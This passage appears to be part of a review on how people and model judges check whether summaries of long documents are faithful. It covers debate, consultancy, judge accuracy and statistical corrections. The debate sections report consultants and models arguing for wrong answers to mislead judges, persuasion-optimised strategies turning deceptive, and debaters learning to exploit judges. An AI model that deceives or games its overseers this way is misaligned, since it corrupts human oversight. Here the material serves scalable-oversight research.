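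The closest test to faithfulness checking, *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024), had only 34 participants. They answered questions about a company's policies using a document and a model's draft answer. Some had to read the document first, highlight the relevant parts, or write their own answer before using the draft. These steps improved the answers overall but didn't significantly reduce the damage from drafts with invented content. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the model's text to it, even when the two conflicted. A checker who only has to choose between "faithful" and "unfaithful" can't combine answers this way, so the same steps may work better for faithfulness checking.

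With a long document, committing to a verdict first also takes a lot of time, because the checker has to do the whole search before getting any help. The help can then improve accuracy but can't save time. Showing the checker evidence without a verdict does save time on supported claims. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the checker still has to search the rest of the document, and this is when they are most tempted to accept a model's confident verdict. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking them took less effort than doing the task alone. Checking a quote from page 212 takes less effort than searching the document, but checking a report that there is no support anywhere in 297 pages takes no less.

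## Judging without reading the document

Some methods don't require the checker to read the document at all. The simplest, judging a text by how it reads, works badly. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three judge models look for errors with and without the source. On a public collection of labelled claims, the judges' balanced accuracy was 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. Access to the source made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though one judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

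Other methods give the checker a substitute for the document, such as a chain of summaries or a debate between two people or models that have read it. Researchers have tested both against the judgments of people who read the whole text.

### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise novels in steps. A program cut each book into about 200 pieces of roughly 600 tokens, and the model summarised each piece in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. In most cases, two more rounds produced a single summary of the book. At each step, the model's input also included earlier summaries from the same level, which provided some context from the story so far.

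Labellers compared two summaries of the same input and chose the better one, judging them only against that input, so they didn't have to read the whole book. At the lowest level, this took about 2.5 minutes of reading and 1.5 minutes per comparison, whereas reading a whole book took over 12 hours on average.

Judging every step for one book would save no time, since 200 comparisons at four minutes each take more than 13 hours. The method saves time because labellers judge only some of the steps and the model learns from those how to do the rest. A model trained only on steps from the opening part of each book summarised whole books about as well as one trained on steps from every part. But the method yields labels only for single steps, not for the finished summary.

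### How a false claim gets through

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. Only the rest of the chapter makes it clear that the request is for a dance, and the model summarised it as a request for "her hand in marriage". A labeller who sees only that passage has little reason to object to that summary.

Suppose the next summary up says that the heroine receives a proposal, and the one above it says that she has a suitor early in the story. Each is faithful to its input, so a labeller should approve both. The final summary can then include a proposal that never happened, even though every labeller did the job correctly.

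This is possible because a claim can count as faithful even if its input only implies it, and a passage can imply something that the rest of the book rules out. Stricter labelling would not fully solve the problem, since a novel can state something on page 50 and contradict it on page 300. Wu and colleagues also mention mysteries, in which an early detail becomes important only later, and themes such as growing resentment, which may consist of many details each too small to include in a chapter summary.

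Ordinary mistakes also add up. Most books go through four rounds of summarising. If each round made 5% of the claims false and no later round corrected them, 81% of the claims in the final summary would be true to the book (0.95⁴).

### What readers of the whole book thought

For the final evaluation, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too new to be in the model's training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which model-written summaries were better.

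The summaries of whole books scored significantly lower than the summaries at any step. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and just over 15% received a 5. On average, they were much worse than summaries written by people. The most common complaint was that the model confused characters and attributed one character's actions to another. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned the presidency.

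Good scores on the steps therefore predicted the quality of the whole summary poorly. It is harder to tell how many claims were false, because the labellers rated each summary as a whole, and their ratings also reflect coverage and coherence.

The chain of summaries is more useful for auditing. Someone who doubts a claim can trace it through the lower summaries to a short passage of the book. For the dance, reading the next page or two would probably reveal the error. Wu and colleagues would have liked labellers to consult the book when the lower summaries were confusing, which would have made the method a form of assisted reading. They decided against it partly because their models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time.

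### Questions from people who read the story

To test a judge who hasn't read a text, researchers need questions that readers of the text can answer but that the judge can't answer from general knowledge. Most debate experiments take them from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts, mostly science fiction stories. Writers read each text in full and wrote questions with four possible answers. Three to five other people then read the text without a time limit and answered the questions, and their majority answer became the gold label.

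Another five people had only 45 seconds per question to skim or search the text. The questions that most of them got wrong, half of the total, form a "hard" subset. All this work cost $9.10 per question. When new readers answered a sample of the questions, their majority answer matched the gold label 93.5% of the time overall and 89.1% on hard questions.

### Short exchanges

In a debate, two sides argue for different answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, on the theory that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

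The early tests on QuALITY let judges see the story for a short time. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowd workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers. Accuracy varied with how the researchers had selected the wrong answer, so each result is a range. Workers who saw only the story were right 63% to 70% of the time. Accuracy rose to 72% to 74% when they also saw short passages that a writer had picked in support of each answer. Adding the writers' arguments to the passages brought no further gain, with accuracy at 68% to 72%.

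These writers had no chance to respond to each other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. It also gave 16 carefully selected judges up to five minutes per decision. Under the simpler of two payment schemes, the judges were right 75% of the time with the passages alone and 72% with both rounds of arguments, not a significant difference. The arguments may have added little because judges can look up a good deal in five minutes when the whole story takes only about 20 minutes to read.

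### Debates about a hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, had read it and argued until the judge chose to stop. Each turn could run to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations that the software verified. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half of the time, in a setup the researchers call consultancy.

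*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters and both people and models as judges. The debates had three rounds and at most 900 words. The table shows how often judges who never saw the story chose the correct answer from two options.

| Study | Debaters or consultant | Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
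|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

At its best, debate made human judges nearly as accurate as people who had read the story. Michael and colleagues estimated that such readers would answer at most about 92.5% of the questions correctly. The judges saw very little of the text, because human debaters quoted only 3.5% of it on average.

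Consultancy failed mainly because the judge depended on one person's choice of evidence. Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Consultants quoted more of the story than debaters did (5.8%), but nobody was there to supply what they left out.

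Consultancy is a harsh comparison, because few real assistants are wrong half of the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a critique of using consultancy as a benchmark for this kind of research. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy.

In 2023, debate appeared no better than consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing, partly because it was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Khan and colleagues later found that as models became more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judge accuracy also rose as training made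 debaters stronger.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, saw the same pattern when they let debating strategies compete and kept the most persuasive ones. In one test on ten questions, the correlation between a strategy's persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy was 0.89. However, in an example run with 100 questions, deceptive strategies overtook those based on rational argument in the last two of 20 generations. More persuasive debaters have helped judges so far, but this may not continue.

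### Why the quotations must be verified

Khan and colleagues note that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right, and a judge who can't see the story couldn't tell which version was real. In their experiments, a program checked every quotation against the story and marked it as verified only if it matched exactly.

They also tested debate without this system, using a model as the judge. Accuracy fell when debaters could only argue, and it was highest when they could only quote. Similarly, crowd workers benefited from selected passages but not from arguments, and Jain and colleagues found that evidence without a verdict helped people most. Free prose seems to help the side that is wrong more than the side that is right.

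Telling judges to be sceptical is not enough. Some model judges accepted quotations marked "unverified" despite instructions not to trust them.

Verifying a quotation proves that its words are in the document, but not that they represent the document fairly. In a debate, the opponent can correct a misleading quotation by quoting the surrounding text. Who selects the text matters more than how much of it the judge sees. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge model only the 11% of the source most relevant to the claims, it still found 98% as many errors as with the full source. But a program chose those passages for their relevance, so the result may not hold for passages chosen by debaters trying to win.

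### "The document never says this"

One question that Parrish and colleagues used is about an alien ship carrying people away. The ship's main concern is to deliver them unharmed, and the two answers differ on whether it is taking them to its masters or to bounty hunters. The writer defending the right answer argued, "Bounty hunters are never mentioned in the story." The opponent replied that, from the context, the masters were probably bounty hunters.

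This is a claim of absence, so no quotation can settle it. A program could check that the word "bounty" never appears, just as it checks a quotation, but the story might describe bounty hunters in other words.

A later counter-argument was stronger because it quoted the ship as saying that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you", which doesn't sound like bounty hunters. Rebutting a false claim with a quote works only when the document contains something that conflicts with the claim.

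A judge who hasn't read the document can ask the side that says a claim has support to produce the supporting passage, and treat a failure to do so as evidence against the claim. This evidence is stronger the more thoroughly that side has searched. Debaters who want to win have good reason to search thoroughly, but even skilled ones overlook things. In Michael and colleagues' study, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, even though the stories were only about 5,000 words long. Debaters would presumably miss more in a 297-page report.

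A false claim of absence, by contrast, is easy to refute with the source text. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and a model answered that the passages it had found did not give the cost. A judge model that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When the judge could also see the passages, it found a price of $100 to $300 per square foot in the first passage.

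### Debates without a hidden document

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that most of the positive results for debate come from experiments in which the judge can't see the reference material. Results are more mixed when the debaters' only advantage is that they are more capable than the judge. On expert-level questions, their weaker judge models were right 49.2% of the time after a standard debate, and 62.1% of the time when the two stronger models could change their minds and had to identify the exact point on which they disagreed. This second method assumes that the models are honest.

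*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half of the judges started with a wrong belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%, still not far above chance, while consultancy made no significant difference. Model judges gave mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

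These results are less discouraging for faithfulness than for expert questions, because what a checker of a long document lacks is mostly information, which debaters can supply by quoting the document. Claims about a novel's themes depend on interpretation, so they are probably closer to the expert questions.

Training models on a judge's verdicts may also teach them to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that this happened less with debate than with ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback, but it predicts that debaters will still learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Debate may also become less reliable as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which debate did best, but every method worked less often as the supervised system became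 stronger.

### From short stories to long reports

The debates about hidden stories differ from faithfulness checking in several ways, starting with length. A 1,000-word debate takes about four minutes to read, and the story takes about 20. A typical summary in Kim and colleagues' study contained 24 claims, so one debate per claim would come to 24,000 words, or an hour and a half of reading. That is much less than the six hours needed for a novel, but far more than the 20 minutes needed for the short story. A 1,000-word debate may also be too short when the evidence is spread across a whole novel, as it was for nearly half the claims that Karpinska and colleagues examined.

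The judges also knew that exactly one of the two answers was right, so a good argument against one was an argument for the other. But a document may support a summary's claim only in part, or not address it at all. Both Michael et al. and Khan et al. used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, which excludes cases where careful readers disagree.

Half of the answers the judges saw were wrong, but most claims in a decent summary are faithful. Suppose that 10 of 100 claims are unfaithful and that a judge classifies both kinds correctly 88% of the time. The judge will flag about 9 of the unfaithful claims and 11 of the faithful ones, so more than half of the flags will be wrong.

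In one set of debates, Khan and colleagues found that human judges were right 94% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. Judges were that confident in about two thirds of their verdicts. A study could accept those verdicts and send the rest to someone who reads the document.

Debate might work better for omissions. A critic can quote an important passage from the document, and the judge, who has the whole summary, can check whether the summary leaves it out. The judge would still have to decide how important the passage is without knowing the rest of the document. None of the experiments with QuALITY tested this.

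## Models as checkers, corrected by a human sample

A judge model can read a whole novel in about a minute and check thousands of claims for far less than human readers cost. It also makes mistakes, but people can check a random sample of its verdicts and use the results to correct its estimate of how many claims are unfaithful.

In most pipelines, one model splits the text into claims and a judge model compares each claim with the source document. The judge receives either the whole document or a few passages chosen by a search tool. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses selected passages to check research agents. It splits the documents into chunks of 15 sentences and selects up to five for each claim. A small model checks these first and accepts the claim if it is more than 99% confident that a chunk supports it. A larger judge model decides the other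 cases. This reduces cost, but the larger model never checks the claims that the small one wrongly accepts, and neither model receives evidence that the search missed.

A third option, when a model has summarised a document in steps, is to trace each claim back through the intermediate summaries to the source, as Metropolitansky and Larson do. On new summaries of the novels from Kim and colleagues' study, their method detected unfaithful claims better than the others they tried.

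### An early test on novels

In 2024, Kim and colleagues compared several kinds of evidence using 723 claims about seven novels, each under 125,000 tokens. Their readers had marked 654 of these claims as faithful and 69 as unfaithful. The test left out claims that readers had marked as partly supported or impossible to verify.

The researchers reported an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for each kind of claim. The last two columns of the table show how many claims the judge got wrong, calculated from these scores and the number of claims. The calculation assumes that the judge gave a verdict on every claim.

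| What the judge saw | F1, faithful | F1, unfaithful | Unfaithful claims caught (of 69) | Faithful claims rejected (of 654) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole book (Claude 3 Opus) | 0.950 | 0.476 | 30 | 27 |
| Whole book (GPT-4 Turbo) | 0.932 | 0.386 | 28 | 48 |
| Readers' quotations | 0.675 | 0.259 | 57 | 315 |
| Five passages from a keyword search | 0.779 | 0.249 | 41 | 219 |
| Nothing from the book | 0.305 | 0.167 | 55 | 534 |

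The best judge, Claude 3 Opus given the whole book, missed more than half of the unfaithful claims, and nearly half of the claims it flagged were faithful. It had the most trouble with claims about things outside the story, claims it judged by common sense, and claims that confused characters.

Keyword search did worse overall because it led the judge to reject a third of the faithful claims. With it, the judge caught 41 errors, more than either judge that had the whole book. Human checkers who read only part of a document also reject faithful claims.

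### How rare errors hide a bad judge

An F1 score of 0.95 on faithful claims doesn't show that a judge can detect unfaithful ones. A judge that labeled all 723 claims faithful without reading the books would get the same score, and its accuracy would be 90.5%, compared with 90.9% for Claude 3 Opus. Its failure would show only in its score on unfaithful claims, which would be zero.

The same problem can make a weak judge look better than a strong one. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues had two models check a set of claims about machine-learning papers against retrieved passages. Qwen2.5-7B beat the stronger GPT-5-mini, apparently because it answered "supported" slightly more often (85.2% of the time, versus 83.1%). When the models were given full manuscripts and different sets of claims, GPT-5-mini scored more than twice as high as Qwen.

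A strong tendency to decline can also look like skill at recognizing unanswerable questions. In *XL-DocBench*, GPT-5.2 correctly declined to answer 88% of the unanswerable questions when working from page images, but got only 23% of all questions right. A model that always declined would get every unanswerable question right and about 14% of the whole set.

### Judges that get the right passage

Model judges began to look much better in 2025. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced HAMLET, an automatic test built on 16 recent novels averaging 101,000 tokens, and reported over 90% agreement with experts.

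HAMLET cuts each novel into chunks of about 4,000 tokens. GPT-4o lists the key facts in a chunk and writes a question whose answer is in the chunk. The models being tested get the whole book and answer in a short summary. GPT-4o then judges each sentence of the summary against only the chunk the question came from.

On 600 examples, GPT-4o's faithfulness verdicts matched those of three graduate students 91.6% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the majority verdict of three crowd workers who saw the same chunks. A GPT-4o judge given the full text reached only 52.9%, and cost $10.50 to run instead of $0.53.

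The 90% figure therefore applies to a judge that is given the right passage, which is possible only because the question came from that passage. With an ordinary summary, nobody knows in advance which pages are relevant to a claim. Judging a sentence against one chunk may also be too strict, since the sentence can draw on another chapter. This could be one reason HAMLET counts only 55% to 58% of sentences as faithful, while Kim and colleagues' readers accepted 70% to 91% of claims, depending on the model.

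Even when a judge sees the whole source, its accuracy can depend on the order of the source's parts. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, had GPT-4o judge summaries from eight collections with human labels. For five collections whose sources consist of several documents or sections, they also changed the order of these parts. The judge's balanced accuracy changed by up to 7.8 percentage points, although order shouldn't affect whether a summary is faithful when the parts are separate news articles. On average, accuracy was lowest when the most relevant part was in the middle.

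The largest change came from a collection of only 90 summaries, so some of it may be chance. The sources were also short, averaging fewer than 8,000 words. Wan and colleagues recommend judging the summary against each part separately and counting a sentence as supported if any part supports it. This was nearly as accurate as using the whole source (63.3% against 64.1%), and the result cannot depend on the order of the parts. But it can't combine evidence from two parts, which many claims about a novel require.

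### Where judges stand in late 2026

Judges used to fail badly on very long inputs. In *LongRM* (2025), judge models had to pick the better of two answers, and nearly all of them were right less than half the time at 128,000 tokens. Several tests from 2026 cover newer models. In *LongNovel* (2026), models judge whether a summary of a novel contains errors. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), which compares small decision models with larger judges, uses pairs of answers, as *LongRM* did. In two tests from the technology analysts AIMultiple, Dilmegani had models confirm or reject a company's reported figures (*VELC-Bench*) and asked them for figures that the document doesn't contain (*HALC-Bench*).

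| Test | Length in tokens | Task | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LongNovel* | 100,000 | Decide whether a summary contains errors | DeepSeek-v4-flash 83%, GPT-5.2 74%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 67% (balanced accuracy) |
| *To Jev or Not to Jev* | 4,000 to 64,000 | Choose the better of two answers | GPT-5.6 about 81% |
| *VELC-Bench* | 850,000 | Confirm or reject one figure | Claude Fable 5: 90% of correct figures, 94% of wrong ones |
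| *HALC-Bench* | Up to the model's limit | Avoid inventing a missing figure | GPT-5.5 98%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 97%, Claude Opus 4.8 81% |
| *XL-DocBench* | 227,000 on average | Answer a question | 44% for the best system, which uses GPT-5.4 |

*LongNovel* is the closest to faithfulness checking. At 100,000 tokens it has only 100 summaries, half of which contain errors, so the 95% range for DeepSeek's score is 75% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did better on shorter texts, but DeepSeek did not. Many of the errors were planted, and the judges gave one verdict per summary instead of one per claim.

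The look-up tests are easier. Dilmegani used only 50 correct and 50 wrong figures, and the wrong ones were off by 8% to 25%. Claude Fable 5 also searched the file with tools instead of reading all of it. Still, these results suggest that current models can usually find and compare a single figure in a file several times as long as a novel. The results for missing figures are also encouraging, because it is hard for people to confirm that a figure is missing. But a specific figure is much easier to search for than a vague claim about a character.

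Newer models have replaced most of those in the table and are probably better judges. But none of these tests measures how often a judge is right about ordinary claims from reports on documents this long, so anyone who uses a judge to check such claims has to measure its accuracy on their own material.

The choice of judge alone can change a result considerably. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models supported clinical claims with verbatim quotations. GPT-5-mini rated 76.3% of GPT-5.4's 527 claims as fully supported, while Grok 4.3 rated 64.1% of the same claims that way. Both judges ranked the five models in the same order, so an uncorrected judge may be good enough to compare models even if its estimates of their error rates are wrong.

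### Correcting for a judge's known error rates

Medical screening tests have the same problem, and Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for them in 1978. It uses the judge's sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and its specificity, which is the share of faithful claims it passes. If *p* is the true share of unfaithful claims, the judge should flag this share of all claims:

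*q* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% flags 900 of 10,000 claims. The estimated true error rate is (0.09 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.75, or 5.3%. About 427 of the flags are correct and 473 are false alarms, and the judge has missed about 107 errors.

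The correction needs no human labels from the new collection, but someone must first measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If they use 500 unfaithful and 2,000 faithful claims, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Labelling about 930 random claims from the collection would give the same precision, so the 2,500 labels save labelling only from the third collection onward, and only if the judge is equally accurate on all three. The 2,500 labels are more useful for comparing models, because an error in the measured specificity shifts every model's estimate by about the same amount.

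The result is very sensitive to that specificity. If the judge passes only 92% of the faithful claims in the new collection, the true error rate is 1.4% rather than 5.3%. If it passes less than 91%, the formula gives a negative error rate.

A judge's accuracy is likely to vary between collections. In *LongNovel*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's balanced accuracy was 76% at 16,000 tokens and 67% at 100,000. In Kim and colleagues' test, Claude 3 Opus scored 0.57 on unfaithful claims from GPT-3.5's summaries but 0.10 on those from GPT-4 Turbo's, although some of these groups were small. The judge's settings also matter. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7's disagreements with the reference labels leaned one way in one configuration (29 to 9) and the other way in another (13 to 20).

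### Correcting with a random sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this problem by measuring the judge's error on the collection itself. People label a random sample of the claims, and the judge labels all of them. An unfaithful verdict counts as 1 and a faithful one as 0. The estimated share of unfaithful claims is the judge's average over all the claims, plus the human average on the sample minus the judge's average on the same sample.

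Suppose people label 400 of the 10,000 claims. They mark 23 as unfaithful, while the judge flags 40, including 18 of those 23. The human rate minus the judge's rate on this sample is (23 − 40) / 400, or −4.25 percentage points. Adding this to the judge's 9% rate across all 10,000 claims gives an estimate of 4.75%, whereas the human labels alone would give 5.75%. The estimates differ because the judge flags 10% of the sample but only 9% of the collection, which suggests that the sample has a slightly higher error rate than the collection.

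This method's estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the judge is, but an inaccurate judge can make it less precise. In this example, the judge raises the standard error from 1.2 percentage points with human labels alone to 1.3. It disagrees with people on 27 claims (5 misses and 22 false alarms), more than the 23 errors people found. As a rough rule, the basic method saves labels only if the judge disagrees with people less often than errors occur.

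A later version of the method, from some of the same researchers, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. The best weight here is about 0.42, which makes the estimate 5.75% − 0.42 × (10% − 9%), or 5.3%, with a standard error of 1.0 percentage point.

The next table shows how many human labels alone would give an estimate as precise as 400 human labels combined with a judge's verdicts on 10,000 claims. The weaker judge has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the stronger one has 90% and 99%.

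| True error rate | Weaker judge, basic method | Weaker judge, weighted | Stronger judge, basic method | Stronger judge, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 440 | 340 | 670 |
| 5% | 320 | 590 | 1,150 | 1,340 |
| 10% | 520 | 720 | 1,600 | 1,730 |
| 30% | 820 | 930 | 1,890 | 1,990 |

When 5% of claims are unfaithful, the weaker judge saves 190 labels with the weighted method, or about 17 hours at the pace of Kim and colleagues' readers. The stronger judge saves 940 labels, or about 85 hours. When only 1% of claims are unfaithful, the stronger judge saves 270 labels. Judges therefore help least when errors are rare, which is also when the human sample has to be largest.

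### When the human sample misleads

Both corrections depend on which claims people label. If people check only the claims the judge flagged, they will find about 427 errors in the example but learn nothing about the 107 it missed. If they choose claims about short documents because these are quicker to check, they will measure only how well the judge handles short documents. They can still sample claims by risk if they weight the verdicts.

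If the human labels are wrong, prediction-powered inference estimates how often people would call a claim unfaithful, not how often claims are unfaithful. With a true rate of 5.3%, human checkers who miss 40% of errors would produce an estimate of about 3.2%, while those who catch every error but wrongly reject 3% of faithful claims would produce about 8.2%. More verdicts from the model judge would make either estimate more precise without correcting its bias.

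Human labels are likely to contain mistakes when documents are long, because an error can escape "even the most vigilant annotators", according to *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026). When a model judge disagrees with a human label, the judge may therefore be right. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people reviewed both the original labels and the model's before deciding which to accept.

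People should still give their first verdict before seeing the judge's, to avoid anchoring. In the example, if people accepted half of the judge's 22 false alarms, the basic method would give 7.5% instead of 4.75%. *Averaging Bias* (2026) hid the models' verdicts from the person who labelled its sample of 492 sentences. Qwen3-32B's verdicts differed from these labels on 10% to 14% of the sentences, depending on the collection, and Llama 3.1 8B's differed on up to 29%. The source documents were probably much shorter than a book, so the same judges might do worse on a book.

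### Judges from the author's own family

A judge may be worse at spotting errors made by a model from its own family, because both may misread the same passages. Suppose the judge in the example catches 80% of other models' errors but only 60% of those made by its own family. If a model from each group makes errors in 5.3% of its claims, the Rogan–Gladen correction, using the 80% rate, will still give 5.3% for the unrelated model but 3.9% for the one from the judge's family. Correcting each model's error rate with a random human-checked sample of its own claims would remove this advantage, but one correction calculated for all the models together would not.

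HAMLET is an extreme case of this circularity. GPT-4o listed the key facts, filtered them, wrote the questions and judged the answers, and it also came first among the six models in the main test. It scored 0.53 for faithfulness on whole summaries, and the next model scored 0.48. Deng and colleagues had experts check each stage, and GPT-4o usually did well. But with an overall match of 91.6%, bias could still explain its 0.05 lead. To rule this out, they would need to compare the judge's mistakes on GPT-4o's sentences with its mistakes on other models' sentences.

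Other studies don't show a clear advantage for related models. In *Verifiable by Construction*, GPT-5-mini gave every model a higher score than Grok 4.3 did. The gap was 11 to 12 percentage points for the two OpenAI models and 5 to 9 for the three Claude models. In proportion to their scores, however, the two larger Claude models gained the most.

For *LongNovel*, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google planted errors in some summaries and labelled others, and two people then checked 204 of the test summaries. At 100,000 tokens, the best judge was a model from DeepSeek, which had no part in writing or labelling the test summaries. In Kim and colleagues' test, Claude 3 Opus caught none of the errors in its own summaries, and GPT-4 Turbo caught none of them either. Across the whole study, only about 2% of the claims in Claude 3 Opus's summaries were unfaithful, so there were very few errors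 to catch.

Judges from different companies can also make the same mistakes, which limits how many errors a vote among them can correct. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore measures the correlation between judges' errors separately from their accuracy. *LongNovel* used a majority vote among DeepSeek-v4-flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. At 100,000 tokens, the vote did no better than DeepSeek alone (82% against 83%). Two weaker judges would add little to a much better one even if all three erred independently, so this result isn't evidence of shared errors.

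The results for all 600 test summaries, from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, are more informative. The three judges' vote was right 82% of the time, compared with about 86% if they had erred independently. That means about 108 wrong verdicts instead of 85. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, but the result is less certain because some of the summaries cover overlapping parts of the same novels.

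## When checkers agree and are wrong

People can share mistakes, just as judge models do. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are unfaithful, and three people give identical verdicts, catching 12 of the 20 and missing the other 8. Their kappa is 1, the maximum, yet their miss rate is 40%. Low agreement shows a problem with either the verdicts or the claims, but high agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are right.

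Researchers can look for shared mistakes by labelling the same texts in more than one way. This multiplies the reading, so most of the evidence comes from documents much shorter than a book.

### Three sets of labels for the same summaries

*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) used three protocols to label the same 96 summaries. Language models wrote three summaries of each of 32 amateur stories from Reddit. The stories average 767 words and the summaries 139, so a checker can read both in under four minutes.

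- **Sentence by sentence:** Three Upwork freelancers who had passed a trial exercise judged every sentence and explained each rejection. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them rejected the same sentence.
- **Expert discussion:** Three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole, then discussed their disagreements until they settled on one verdict.
- **GPT-4 suggestions:** GPT-4 listed possible inconsistencies, and three Upwork freelancers wrote a response to each before judging the whole summary.

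The researchers then merged the results. They accepted all the errors from the sentence and expert protocols, but reviewed those from the suggestion protocol by hand and removed the ones that weren't real. This left 60 unfaithful summaries and 36 faithful ones.

| Protocol | Agreement (Fleiss's kappa) | Summaries flagged | Unfaithful summaries missed (of 60) | Faithful summaries flagged (of 36) |
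|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence by sentence | 0.85 | 35 | 25 | 0 |
| Expert discussion | 0.27 | 43 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-4 suggestions | 0.23 | 65 | 10 | 15 |

The sentence protocol had the highest agreement but missed the most unfaithful summaries. The kappas aren't strictly comparable, because the 0.85 is for single sentences and smaller units tend to raise agreement. The experts' 0.27 was also measured before their discussion, when all three agreed on only 46% of the summaries. Still, a study that used only the sentence protocol would have reported almost perfect agreement while missing 42% of the unfaithful summaries.

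The two zeros in the last column result from how the researchers merged the labels. They treated every flag from the sentence and expert protocols as correct, so neither protocol could have a false alarm. The 60 also partly reflects the researchers' own judgment, since they served as the experts and reviewed the suggestions.

All three protocols caught 20 of the unfaithful summaries, whose errors mostly concern central events. The errors that at least one protocol missed are often small details or twists of meaning that readers skip over. In one story, a man approaches a woman on Valentine's Day and reports that "Her heart was mine", and only the ending reveals that he wants to eat it. The sentence protocol missed the error in a summary that said he dreams of finding love. Only the suggestion protocol caught a summary in which one man both rejects a woman and calls her a Karen, when in the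 story it is his husband who calls her that.

Annotators also accepted suggested errors that weren't there. With the suggestion protocol, they flagged 36 summaries that had passed under the sentence protocol. Of these, 21 were unfaithful and 15 were faithful. In one case, GPT-4 flagged a summary for calling a character named Hope a victim of a curse, on the grounds that the curse was aimed at her father. The annotators agreed, but Hope says in the story that the curse condemned her to her present life too.

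Incomplete labels also distort tests of judge models. Against the sentence labels, a GPT-4 judge using Kim and colleagues' claim-by-claim method had a balanced accuracy of 67%, close to the experts' 69%. The scores were this close only because 19 real errors that the experts found were counted as false alarms. Against the merged labels, the judge scored 65% and the experts 86%. The 86% is somewhat inflated because the researchers had accepted all of the experts' flags.

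The sentence protocol may miss even more errors in summaries from better models. Of the 15 errors it caught in summaries from the three older models, 6 had been missed by one of the three annotators. For the three newer models, it was 15 of 20.

### The choice of annotators

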